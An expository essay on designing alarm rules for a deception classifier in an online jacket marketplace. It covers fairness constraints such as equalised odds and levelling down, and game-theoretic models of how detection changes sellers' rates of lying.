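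Unlike a cap on the false-positive rate, this limit makes the alarm rule depend on p. If only 10% of claims were lies, the classifier would output "lie" for 170 claims, and the staff could test 71% of them. So as lies become more common, each liar's chance of being tested falls, which is probably the opposite of what the marketplace wants.

Randomizing the alarm can also help when p is fixed but the designer knows nothing about its value. To minimize the worst-case error rate when the costs are equal, she should sound the alarm after every "lie" output and about 9% of "truth" outputs. The detector then misclassifies 18.2% of both lies and truths, so its overall error rate is 18.2% whatever the value of p. Under the rule (1, 0), the error rate could be as high as 20%.

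### Equal error rates across groups

A threshold based on how bad each kind of error is will usually leave different groups with different error rates, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out. For example, the marketplace might have listings in English and French, but a classifier that learned mostly from the English ones. It has the usual h of 0.8 and f of 0.1 on English listings, but an h of 0.7 and f of 0.2 on French ones. In both languages 20% of the claims are lies, and a missed lie is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for the likelihood ratio is 2. A "lie" output has a likelihood ratio of 8 in English and 3.5 in French, so the marketplace should warn after every one. Honest sellers who write in French then get warnings twice as often as those who write in English.

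Hardt and colleagues propose two standards for such cases. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group, as they were in the earlier example of new and established sellers. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires equal rates only among people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. In the marketplace these are the honest sellers, so equal opportunity means equal false-positive rates.

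To meet either standard, the designer sets four alarm probabilities, one for each combination of label and group. The expected cost and the equality conditions are both linear in these probabilities, so standard software can find the rule with the lowest expected cost almost instantly by linear programming. The solutions for the marketplace are below, with costs per 1,000 listings in each language.

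| Requirement | English (FPR, TPR) | French (FPR, TPR) | Cost, English | Cost, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.7) | 160 | 280 |
| Equal opportunity | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.35) | 160 | 340 |
| Equalised odds | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | 280 | 280 |

Under equal opportunity, the marketplace flips a coin after each "lie" output in French. This halves the risk of a warning for honest French sellers, but also halves the share of French lies that the detector catches.

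Equalised odds changes only the English detector. No alarm rule can bring the French rates to (0.1, 0.8), because that pair lies outside the French parallelogram, so the English rates have to move to (0.2, 0.7). This requires an a_L of about 0.84 and an a_T of about 0.13. Per 1,000 English listings, the detector now misses 60 lies instead of 40 and puts warnings on 160 honest claims instead of 80. The classifier had labelled about 93 of those 160 "truth".

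If false alarms and missed lies were equally bad, the threshold would be 4, which is above the French ratio of 3.5, and the least harmful way to equalise both rates would be to switch the detector off in both languages.

Hardt and colleagues find the same ordering in real data. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they calculated how much profit a lender could make under different constraints on how it treated four racial groups. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%. Equalised odds lowers profit so much because the lender must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

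Measured gaps between groups also depend on how many people a system selects. If a staff shortage forced the marketplace to halve a_L in both languages, the gap in false-positive rates would shrink from 10 percentage points to 5, although the classifier would be no fairer. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) reports that, on a widely used dataset about adults' incomes, measured fairness varies greatly as the selection threshold changes.

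Equal error rates also don't make a warning mean the same thing in each group. If only 10% of French claims were lies, a warning under equalised odds would be correct 47% of the time in English and 28% of the time in French. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this conflict geometrically. When lies are more common in one group than another, only a perfect classifier can satisfy equalised odds and also report probabilities that mean the same thing in both groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that changing the stakes of the decision can resolve a related conflict, between equal error rates and equal precision, but only if people respond to the stakes.

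### Making a detector worse for the sake of equality

What happens to the English detector is usually called levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the objection to it with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can first relabel some doubtful Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients as "low risk". Doctors will then miss cancers they would otherwise have found, without helping any Black patient.

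This also happens in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that one method of adjusting thresholds to equalise odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta adopted under a legal settlement to even out who sees its advertisements raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. Such losses are easy to overlook because, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, researchers often report only the gap between groups and not each group's rate.

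The main reply is that equalised odds gives the marketplace a stronger incentive to improve the classifier. Suppose only 500 of 10,000 listings are in French. Without a fairness requirement, making the classifier as good in French as it is in English would save the marketplace 60 units of cost. Under equalised odds it would save 1,200, because the English detector could also return to its old rates. Hardt and colleagues make this point about small groups, which a company may otherwise consider too unimportant to classify well.

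This argument is good only when the company can improve the classifier. A designer who is stuck with her classifier bears the penalty but has no way to respond to it. The penalty also falls on honest English sellers, who get more warnings, and on buyers of English-listed jackets, who see more unmarked lies. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend adjusting the outputs only when better data and features are no longer an option.

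In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) suggest collecting extra information about people or groups who are hard to classify until the predictions about them are good enough. On data about poverty in Mexican households and about American incomes, their system made fewer errors for both groups than a randomised method with the same information budget. The marketplace could try this by asking French sellers for two more photographs.

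Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum standard for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also uses a baseline for each group to rule out levelling down. With a minimum, nobody has a reason to make the English detector worse, but the French detector still has to improve. To catch 80% of French lies with the present classifier, the marketplace would have to warn after a third of the "truth" outputs as well, and 47% of honest French sellers would get a warning. A minimum catch rate is therefore practical only if the group can tolerate the false alarms that come with it.

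Retraining might avoid some of the damage. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show that correcting a classifier after training can be far worse than building equalised odds into its training. This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues, who guarantee a good result only if the original score was close to the best possible. A bare "lie" or "truth" label may discard much of the classifier's information. Still, correction after training often works well in practice. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared corrections before, during and after training on privacy-protecting synthetic data, and found that those made after training reduced the gaps between groups most reliably.

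### Leaving it to chance

Many people also dislike deciding by coin toss. Pleiss and colleagues propose a method that withholds a classifier's predictions for randomly chosen people, but they call it "fundamentally unsatisfactory" because most practitioners would object to coin tosses in health care or criminal justice. Noriega-Campero and colleagues add that the people who lose the toss are chosen by chance, not because the classifier is least certain about them.

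Fixed rules can be arbitrary too. A cutoff on a score can give opposite results to two people with nearly the same score. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) recommends drawing the cutoff at random so that similar people have similar chances, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that drawing it from a suitable distribution can achieve this where a single cutoff can't. Ruling out randomness can also leave only bad rules. In a small example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only deterministic rules that accept two groups at equal rates accept everyone or no one. Both are wrong half the time, while a randomised rule is wrong three eighths of the time.

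The argument about cutoffs is weaker for the marketplace than it seems, because with only two labels, no listing falls just above or below a cutoff. The coin flip also puts warnings on some listings but not on others with the same label, so their sellers are equal only in their chance of a warning.

How the marketplace randomises also matters. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study ways to turn a randomised classifier into a fixed one that always gives the same person the same answer. One way is to compute a fixed but random-looking number from each listing and warn if it is low enough. The overall rates stay close to their targets, but two nearly identical jackets can get different results. Another way is to draw one number for the whole marketplace. Similar listings then get similar treatment, but under the rule (0.5, 0) either every "lie" output triggers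 a warning or none does, so the marketplace would meet its 5% cap only on average over many draws. Wu and colleagues also construct a compromise that usually gives similar listings the same number.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends randomizing on moral grounds. Following the philosopher John Broome, it argues that when several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery respects each claim by giving everyone a chance. This argument fits the marketplace with 240 suspicious jackets and time to test only 120, because the evidence against all 240 is the same. It is much harder to apply to the 93 honest English sellers who get warnings under equalised odds. The classifier had labelled their claims "truth", and the marketplace warns buyers about them only so that its error rate in English matches its error rate in French.

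## How the alarm rule changes the rate of lying

A seller who knows his jacket leaks will lie more or less often depending on how likely a warning is and how he expects buyers to respond if there isn't one. Buyers, in turn, will consider how often such sellers lie. A game between a sender and a receiver can model both decisions. The game below is only an illustration, simple enough to give a formula for the rate of lying.

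### Sellers, buyers and the cost of a lie

A share m of the sellers are high types, with waterproof jackets, and the rest are low types, with leaky ones. High types always claim to be high. A low type can admit that his jacket leaks, which earns him nothing, or claim to be high at a cost k, between 0 and 1. The cost might be the time he needs to stage convincing photographs, and he incurs it whether or not the buyer believes him. If the buyer accepts his claim and buys the jacket, he gains 1. She accepts if the probability of a high type, given the detector's signal, is at least r. The buyer and seller both know the detector's TPR and FPR.

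Let q be the probability that a low type lies. If there is no detector, the buyer weighs the m high types against the (1 − m)q liars. She accepts if m/(m + (1 − m)q) is at least r, which means that q is at most

R = m(1 − r) / ((1 − m)r)

So R is the highest rate of lying at which buyers still trust a bare claim. In the game, R is below 1 by assumption. If R were above 1, buyers would accept every claim even if all the low types lied, so nothing would deter lying. In the earlier marketplace, where 900 of 1,200 jackets were waterproof, R would be above 1 if buyers needed only an even chance that a jacket was waterproof.

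With a detector, the highest q that buyers will accept depends on the signal. The detector stays silent on a fraction 1 − FPR of true claims and 1 − TPR of lies, so buyers accept after silence if q is at most R(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR). Similarly, they accept after an alarm if q is at most R·FPR/TPR. For any informative detector, the limit after silence is above R and the limit after an alarm is below it.

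Now suppose that buyers accept after silence and reject after an alarm. A lie then succeeds with probability 1 − TPR, so it is worth telling if 1 − TPR > k, that is, if TPR < 1 − k.

When the TPR is below 1 − k, lying pays for as long as buyers trust silence. More low types lie until either all of them do or silence is only just convincing, which gives

q = the smaller of 1 and R(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)

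If q is below 1, buyers are indifferent between accepting and rejecting a claim that raises no alarm, so they can accept some of these claims and reject others. Low types must also be indifferent between lying and not lying, or they would all make the same choice. They are indifferent when buyers accept such a claim with probability k/(1 − TPR), because a lie then succeeds with probability k overall and its expected gain equals its cost.

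When the TPR is above 1 − k, a lie loses money if buyers reject every claim that carries an alarm. But if nobody lied, every alarm would be a false one, buyers would learn to ignore alarms, and lying would pay again. The rate of lying therefore settles where buyers are indifferent after an alarm:

q = R·FPR/TPR

Buyers now always accept when there is no alarm, and accept after an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − k)/TPR. A lie again succeeds with probability k.

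If the TPR is exactly 1 − k, the game has several equilibria. Low types are indifferent when buyers accept after silence and reject after an alarm. Buyers are willing to do this at any q between R·FPR/TPR and the smaller of 1 and R(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR). The theory doesn't determine which of these rates will occur.

### Why lying rises and then collapses

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sellers have waterproof jackets (m = 0.3), buyers need at least an even chance that a jacket is waterproof (r = 0.5), and a lie costs 30% of what a sale is worth (k = 0.3). Then R is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, and the formula for q changes when the TPR passes 0.7. With the usual classifier (h = 0.8, f = 0.1), the results are as follows.

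| Alarm rule | TPR | FPR | Low types who lie (q) | Number of lies | Chance of acceptance after silence | Chance of acceptance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 43% | 300 | 0.3 | no alarms |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 68% | 475 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.6 | 0.075 | 99% | 694 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 38 | 1 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.55 | 26% | 183 | 1 | 0.22 |
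| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 43% | 300 | no silence | 0.3 |

Without warnings, low types tell 300 lies alongside the 300 honest claims, and buyers are only just willing to accept a claim. If the marketplace starts to warn after half of the "lie" outputs, a claim without a warning becomes more credible. Buyers accept such claims more often, so more low types lie, even though 40% of their lies now fail. This persuasive effect increases lying until a claim without a warning is again only just convincing.

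The persuasive effect can cancel nearly all of the detector's benefit. Under the rule (0.5, 0), sellers tell 475 lies. The marketplace puts warnings on 190 of them and leaves 285 unmarked, compared with 300 when there was no detector. If sellers had kept lying at the old rate, 180 lies would have gone unmarked. For buyers to stay indifferent, there must be as many unmarked lies as unmarked honest claims, so the number of unmarked lies falls only because 15 honest sellers get false alarms.

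The effect stops growing once buyers accept every claim that raises no alarm. Under the rule (0.75, 0) they already accept three quarters of these claims, and with a slightly higher a_L they accept them all. From then on, each increase in the TPR makes lies fail more often, and buyers can't offset this by accepting more claims. Once the TPR passes 0.7, a lie isn't worth its cost even if buyers accept all of these claims. Most low types then stop lying, which is called the dissuasive effect.

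The lying rate falls abruptly from 100% to 5% when a_L rises from 0.87 to 0.88, which raises the TPR from 0.696 to 0.704. In a real marketplace, some sellers would find lying easier than others, so the fall would probably be more gradual. Even so, a marketplace that introduced warnings cautiously could see lying get worse at each step and conclude that warnings don't work, when slightly more frequent warnings would have reduced lying.

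Beyond the rule (1, 0), lying becomes more common again. Under (1, 0.5), an alarm is weak evidence of a lie, so buyers will tolerate more lies before they stop accepting claims with alarms. Under (1, 1), every claim has an alarm, and lying is as common as it was with no alarms.

Yang and colleagues find the same non-monotonic pattern in their model, which also allows false alarms. They call detection more accurate if the TPR is higher and the FPR is lower. More accurate detection makes a low type more likely to lie when the TPR is low and less likely to lie when it is high. This is consistent with both formulas for q, since a higher TPR or a lower FPR raises R(1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR) and lowers R·FPR/TPR. The move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) raises both rates, so it doesn't make the detector more accurate in their sense and isn't a counterexample. The cost k, the switch at 1 − k and the percentages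 in the table belong to the illustration and are not their results.

The results in the illustration depend heavily on k, the cost of lying. If k were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the dissuasive effect would start only above a TPR of 0.9. Every low type would then lie under the rule (1, 0), compared with 5% when k is 0.3. Even a designer who knows everything about her classifier therefore can't predict how many low types will lie if she doesn't know her sellers' cost of lying.

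### A sender who commits to a policy

Min and Ederer find that better detection leads to more lying, and that lying does not collapse at high detection rates. Their sender commits to her policy in advance, like a manufacturer who decides how to label jackets before she knows which batches leak. Their basic model has no false alarms.

While detection is weak, the manufacturer labels every waterproof batch correctly and calls just enough leaky ones waterproof to leave buyers indifferent when they see no flag. In the notation above, she lies about a leaky batch with probability R/(1 − TPR), which matches the illustrative game with a low TPR and no false alarms. With the same m and r, she lies about 43% of leaky batches when there is no detector and about 71% when the detector catches 40% of lies. The extra lies fully offset the detector, leaving both sides as well off as they would be without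 it.

This stops when the TPR reaches 1 − R, here 57%, because by then she lies about every leaky batch. Above that, she starts calling some waterproof batches leaky. If the detector catches 80% of lies, her best policy is to lie about 95% of leaky batches and 56% of waterproof ones.

The manufacturer loses no sales by telling the second kind of lie, which is to label a waterproof jacket "leaky". If the detector flags the label, buyers know that the jacket is waterproof and accept it. If the detector misses the lie, buyers are indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and they accept. They reject only a jacket with the label "waterproof" and a flag. By labeling some waterproof jackets "leaky", the manufacturer can therefore also sell some leaky jackets under that label, which is honest for them and so never flagged.

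Min and Ederer motivate their result with the example of Donald Trump, whose rate of false statements rose during his first presidency as fact-checkers scrutinized him more. The model can explain this rise, but so can many other changes in those years, and one politician is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

Commitment makes this policy credible. Without it, the manufacturer would call every leaky batch waterproof, and buyers who expected that would stop trusting her. In an extension, Min and Ederer suppose that her commitment binds only with some probability, and that otherwise she can say whatever she likes. If the detector catches 40% of lies, she has to be honest about at least 29% of leaky batches for buyers to accept an unflagged claim. If her commitment binds less than 29% of the time, she can't be that honest, and stronger detection no longer leads her to lie more in the way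 just described.

In the illustrative game nobody commits to anything, yet the same formula holds at a low TPR. The cost k replaces commitment, since even a tiny cost gives low types a reason to be honest some of the time. If k is exactly zero, a low type loses nothing by lying, and buyers can keep his lies in check only by rejecting every claim. So lying can rise without commitment, as long as something else keeps low types from always lying.

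The collapse, however, does require a penalty for being caught. Min and Ederer's sender doesn't mind being caught lying about a leaky jacket, because buyers would also reject the jacket if they believed an honest label. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a dislike of being caught would create a trade-off that largely works against their result.

### An adviser who partly shares the receiver's interests

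Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and Consequences*, studies a sender who wants only a small distortion. For example, a shop assistant knows how warm a jacket the customer needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants her to buy one that is warmer by b. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the warmth of the jacket she buys and the warmth that person wants. As in Min and Ederer's basic model, there are no false alarms. Balbuzanov asks whether complete honesty can be an equilibrium, in which the assistant always names the warmth the customer needs and she always follows his advice.

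It can, because the customer can respond to a flag in a way that he dislikes. If the detector flags a recommendation below 0.5, she buys the warmest jacket in the shop, and if it flags one of 0.5 or more, she buys the thinnest. A lie is therefore a gamble between the jacket he names and one at least 0.5 away from it. Even if his preferred warmth lies at the best point between the two, his expected loss is the variance of the gamble, which is at least TPR(1 − TPR)/4. Honesty costs him b². He has no reason to lie if

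TPR(1 − TPR)/4 ≥ b²

If b is 0.1, he loses 0.01 by being honest. With a detector that catches only one lie in ten, he loses at least 0.0225 by lying, so even a weak detector can support complete honesty. Allowing for other responses to a flag, complete honesty is possible for this b at any TPR from about 4% to about 98%. If b is larger than 0.25, it isn't possible at any TPR below 100%.

Honesty fails again when detection is almost perfect. Suppose the detector catches 99% of lies and the customer needs a warmth of 0.9, so the assistant wants to sell her the warmest jacket. He can use the flag to send her a message by recommending a flimsy jacket with a warmth of 0.1. The detector will almost certainly flag it, and she will then buy the warmest. If the detector catches every lie, complete honesty is possible again.

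Complete honesty is only one of several equilibria. Balbuzanov shows that the uninformative equilibria of ordinary cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty and nobody can detect it, still exist at any TPR below 1. The honest equilibrium also requires that the customer would respond to a flag by believing that the liar was hiding an extreme need for warmth or for a thin jacket. She never sees a flag if the assistant is honest, so her experience could not confirm or correct that belief.

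Vague statements help in this model. If the assistant can say "at least this warm", complete honesty is possible at any TPR of 0.5 or more, as long as b is below 0.25. He can use a different phrase for each level of warmth, so the customer can work out the exact level, and he can't exaggerate it without saying something false. In Min and Ederer's model, by contrast, vagueness makes detection useless, because a sender with opposed interests uses one vague statement for both good and bad jackets.

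### Senders who want the receiver to guess wrong

In the models so far, an honest seller of a good jacket wants buyers to believe him. *Detection Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004) studies a game in which the sender wants to be disbelieved even when he tells the truth. The sender sees which of two equally likely states has occurred and makes a statement about it, and the receiver guesses whether the statement is true. The receiver wins if she guesses correctly; otherwise the sender wins.

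With no detector, the sender lies half of the time. If the receiver notices a lie with probability TPR and never mistakes a truth for a lie, the sender lies with probability 1/(2 − TPR). He lies 63% of the time if she notices 40% of lies, and 83% if she notices 80%. When she notices nothing suspicious, she has more reason to believe him, so telling the truth becomes a worse way to fool her. This resembles the persuasive effect, except that here the sender tells the truth less often because she would believe it.

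In Holm's example of an interrogation, an army captures an enemy officer who knows which of two towns his side will attack, and convinces him that it has an excellent lie detector. The officer expects his captors to trust any answer that the device doesn't flag. Holm concludes that the officer will probably lie, so his captors should defend the town he didn't name. This can work even if the device doesn't exist, but it fails if the officer realizes what they are doing, because he can then mislead them by telling the truth.

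Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu study a similar conflict in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, but they include false alarms. Their main application is a computer network under attack. The defender runs real systems and honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user visits. She wants the attacker to mistake each for the other, so she may fake activity on a honeypot or hide it on a real system. The attacker uses the detector to look for signs of this deception.

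In a game-theoretic model where a defender tells an attacker which type of system he faces, an aggressive detector, whose TPR is above 1 − FPR, leads the defender to tell the truth at least half of the time, while a conservative one leads her to lie at least half of the time. The result assumes that both kinds of wrong guess harm the attacker equally and that neither type of system is so common that he ignores the detector's evidence. With a conservative detector, a lie has a good chance of going undetected. An aggressive detector often raises a false alarm when the defender is honest, and the attacker then guesses wrong, as she wants, so she has more reason to tell the truth.

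When the two types are equally common, the receiver's indifference conditions give a lying rate of (1 − FPR)/(2 − TPR − FPR) for a conservative detector and FPR/(TPR + FPR) for an aggressive one. Without false alarms, the conservative formula reduces to Holm's. The rates for the running classifier are very different from those in the jacket market.

| Alarm rule | TPR + FPR | Lying by sellers of leaky jackets | Lying by the network defender |
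|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.45 | 68% | 61% |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.675 | 99% | 70% |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 5% | 82% |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.45 | 26% | 38% |

The network defender's lying rate also changes abruptly, but at a different point. It drops from 82% to 18% once the detector raises an alarm after about 9% of "truth" outputs as well as after every "lie" output, which is where the detector changes from conservative to aggressive. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which adds alarms after half of the "truth" outputs, makes the defender much more honest and the sellers less honest. False alarms give the defender a reason to tell the truth, but in the jacket market they only make alarms less credible, which helps liars.

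Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu also mention product reviews as an application. Their assumptions fit this case poorly, because someone selling a good product doesn't want buyers to think it is bad. So their finding that a high TPR encourages more honesty than a low FPR may not hold for a marketplace.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is clearest for a detector that never raises a false alarm, since all these models can include one. The table uses m = 0.3, r = 0.5 and k = 0.3 where they apply, and b = 0.1 for the shop assistant.

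| Model | No detector | Detector catches 40% of lies | Detector catches 80% of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative game | 43% of low types lie | 71% | 0% |
| Min and Ederer | Lies in 43% of bad states | 71% | 95%, and lies in 56% of good states |
| Balbuzanov | Complete honesty impossible | Complete honesty possible | Complete honesty possible |
| Holm | 50% of statements are lies | 63% | 83% |

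Most of the differences come from how a caught liar fares compared with someone who told the truth. Min and Ederer's manufacturer fails to sell a leaky jacket whether she is caught lying or tells the truth, so a flag can't deter her and only the persuasive effect is left. The seller in the illustrative game is worse off by k if he is caught than if he tells the truth, which deters him once he is caught often enough. If the shop assistant is caught, the customer may leave with a jacket the assistant thinks is far too thin, whereas if he had been honest, the customer would have chosen one only slightly cooler than he wanted. Even a small risk of a flag can therefore outweigh his gain from lying.

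So these results don't contradict one another, and which of them applies to a marketplace depends on its sellers. A seller who can relist a leaky jacket under a new name within a minute is close to Min and Ederer's case, and warnings may well lead him to lie more. A seller who has spent years building a shop's reputation has more to lose from a failed lie.

Holm's model and that of Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu also differ because, in both, neither type of sender wants the receiver to know the truth. Lying is just one of two ways to mislead her, so a higher rate of lying doesn't mean she knows less. If the captured officer lies 83% of the time, his captors learn more from his answer than if he lies half of the time.

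In Min and Ederer's model and in Holm's, detection encourages senders to lie only when silence is evidence of honesty. Under Min and Ederer's state detection, the detector reveals the truth equally often whether or not the sender lied, so the receiver learns nothing from silence, and the sender's best policy is the same as if there were no detector. Holm gets a matching result when he adds signals that confirm true statements. If the receiver is as likely to recognise a truth as a lie, the lying rate stays at 50%, and if she is better at recognising truths, the sender lies less than half the time. Similarly, if a marketplace tested a random sample of jackets and published every result, good or bad, the credibility of the untested listings would not change.

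It is harder to explain why Min and Ederer disagree with Dziuda and Salas's *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), another paper in which the sender and receiver have opposed interests. According to Min and Ederer, Dziuda and Salas find that detection reduces lying when the sender can't commit to a policy. Balbuzanov notes that an early version of Dziuda and Salas's paper used a model of storytelling to explain why lies are detectable, in which liars with limited memories contradict themselves.

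Commitment can't fully explain why the two papers differ, though Min and Ederer regard it as the main difference. In their model without commitment, lying doesn't fall as detection improves. The sender always claims that the state is good once detection is strong enough, and several rates of lying are possible when detection is weak. Dziuda and Salas also restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message, and they choose a special setting in which only one informative equilibrium remains. Some of the fall in lying presumably comes from those choices.

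Luo and Rozenas, whose work Min and Ederer also discuss, find another pattern. Their sender commits only in part and lies by misreporting the evidence she receives. She lies only when the probability of detection is intermediate, so, like the jacket sellers, she lies most somewhere between no detection and very good detection.

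## The best alarm rule when speakers respond to it

The rate of lying depends on the alarm rule, so the designer has to work out how sellers and buyers will respond to each rule and then choose the one whose outcome she prefers. Yang, Yao and Zhou solve this problem in their model and find that, for any true-positive rate, the designer chooses the lowest feasible false-positive rate. Because false alarms are possible, she chooses an intermediate true-positive rate. They also find that the best detector may raise an alarm about a smaller share of disinformation when its classifier is better at distinguishing high types from low types.

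To test these results on the illustrative jacket game, suppose its designer wants buyers to do as well as possible. A buyer gains 1 − r from a waterproof jacket, loses r on a leaky one and gets nothing if she doesn't buy, so she accepts a claim only if the probability that the jacket is waterproof is at least r. The table keeps the earlier values (m = 0.3, r = 0.5, k = 0.3, h = 0.8, f = 0.1).

| Alarm rule | Buyers' total gain per 1,000 sellers | An honest seller's chance of a sale |
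|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 30% |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 48% |
| (0.75, 0) | 0 | 69% |
| (1, 0) | 131 | 91% |
| (1, 0.5) | 58 | 57% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 30% |
| Buyers know each jacket's type | 150 | 100% |

Buyers gain nothing from the first three rules, because low types lie so often that buyers are only just willing to accept a claim without a warning. Honest sellers gain from the second and third, because buyers accept their claims more often. A marketplace that surveyed only its sellers could therefore think that a weak detector was working well.

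Once the TPR is above 0.7, buyers accept every claim that has no warning. These claims come from m(1 − FPR) high types and (1 − m)q(1 − TPR) liars. Claims with a warning add nothing to the buyers' gain, because buyers are indifferent about them. Putting in the lying rate, q = R·FPR/TPR, and simplifying gives

Buyers' gain per seller = m(1 − r)(1 − FPR/TPR)

The ratio FPR/TPR is the inverse of the alarm's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alarm indicates a lie. So when the detector deters most lies, the buyers' gain depends only on the likelihood ratio. Under the rule (1, 0), the likelihood ratio is 8, and buyers get seven eighths of what they would gain if they knew everything.

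### As few false alarms as possible

The formula supports the first result because a higher FPR always lowers the gain at a given TPR. If the marketplace kept its TPR at 0.8 but let the FPR rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the buyers' gain would fall from 131 to about 113, and the share of low types who lie would double to 11%.

Below a TPR of 0.7, the best alarm rule depends on the designer's goal. At a TPR of 0.6, 99% of low types lie if the FPR is 0.075, but only 86% lie if it is 0.2, because the absence of an alarm then reassures buyers less. A designer who only wanted fewer lies would therefore choose the higher FPR. Buyers would gain nothing at either FPR, and an honest seller's chance of a sale would fall from 69% to 60%. So the case for the efficient frontier is that it leads to better decisions, even though it doesn't always lead to fewer lies.

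### Why the highest true-positive rate is too high

The second result also holds in the game. As the designer raises the TPR along the frontier, the buyers' gain stays at or near zero until the TPR reaches 0.7, where it jumps to 131 and stays there up to a TPR of 0.8. Beyond that, the added alarms after "truth" outputs steadily reduce the gain to zero at a TPR of 1, where every claim has a warning.

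The highest TPR is a bad choice because of false alarms. If the detector never flagged a true claim, FPR/TPR would be zero and buyers would gain the full 150 at any TPR above 0.7, including 1. In Min and Ederer's basic model, which has no false alarms, the receiver's payoff rises with the probability of detection once that probability is high enough, so she would want it to be as high as possible.

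In the jacket game, every a_L above 0.875 with a_T = 0 gives the same gain to buyers, the same lying rate and the same chance of a sale for an honest seller. A designer who also wants fewer alarms, perhaps because sellers complain about them, would therefore randomise after "lie" outputs. With a_L = 0.88, the marketplace would issue about 53 warnings per 1,000 sellers, compared with 60 at a_L = 1.

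That is a small saving for the risk involved. With a_L at 0.88, the detector deters lying only if k is above 0.296, while the rule (1, 0) deters it for any k above 0.2. If the true cost of a lie were 0.28, every low type would lie under the randomised rule, and the buyers' gain would drop to 33. Unless the designer knows the sellers' costs very well, she should sound the alarm at every "lie" output.

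When speakers lose little by lying, the best detector may not deter anyone. If k is 0.1, deterring lies requires warnings after more than half of the "truth" outputs, and buyers then gain at most 58. Under (1, 0), all 700 low types lie. The detector catches 560 of them, leaving 140 lies and 270 honest claims without a warning. Buyers accept all of these claims and gain 65, so the designer should let the low types lie and use the detector to filter out most of the lies.

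Even the liars are better off in this case than without a detector. Each succeeds with probability 0.2 at a cost of 0.1. Without a detector, buyers would be so suspicious that a liar would only break even. Similarly, in the game studied in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, deceptive senders sometimes benefit from very accurate detectors.

That paper also concludes that receivers do best when the detector's two error rates are equal. With the marketplace's classifier, the rule (1, 0.09) makes them equal, and it also minimised the worst-case error rate. In the network game with two equally common types, the attacker would guess correctly 82% of the time under this rule, the same as under (1, 0), but only 62% of the time under (1, 0.5). In the jacket market, buyers get 117 under the equal-error rule, less than the 131 they get under (1, 0).

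The attacker's success depends on whichever is weaker evidence, an alarm or silence, and the two are equally strong when the error rates are equal. Once lying has collapsed, jacket buyers gain in proportion to the strength of the alarm alone, so they gain nothing from making alarms and silence equally strong.

### Better classifiers and fewer alarms

The third result of Yang, Yao and Zhou, which they call counter-intuitive, is that the designer may respond to a better classifier by choosing to catch a smaller share of lies.

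The illustrative game doesn't reproduce this result when k is 0.3. If h were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best TPR would be just above 0.7, and the designer would reach it by warning after every "lie" output and slightly more than a quarter of the "truth" outputs. When h is 0.8, any TPR from just above 0.7 up to 0.8 is equally good, so she has no reason to choose a lower TPR with the better classifier.

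The result can appear when k is 0.1, though. With the weaker classifier (h = 0.6 and f = 0.1), if every low type lied under the rule (1, 0), 280 lies and 270 honest claims would carry no warning, and buyers wouldn't trust claims without one. The designer can then help buyers only by deterring lies, which requires a TPR just above 90%. At that rate, about 78% of honest claims carry a warning, and buyers gain only 21. If h rises to 0.8, the designer can use the detector as a filter, as described above, which lowers the TPR to 80% and triples the buyers' gain.

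A better classifier can therefore make deterrence unnecessary, so the designer can avoid the many false alarms that deterrence required. This explains the pattern only in the illustration. Yang, Yao and Zhou's model is different, and their result may well have another cause.

### Tagging posts on a social network

In some design problems the best rule is to pass on the classifier's output unchanged. *Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (Yang, Li and Zhu, 2024) studies a social network that tags posts as real or fake. The writer of a post chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes the post more likely to be authentic. The network's detector sometimes misjudges posts. The network commits to a tagging policy in advance, and everyone knows the policy and the detector's error rates.

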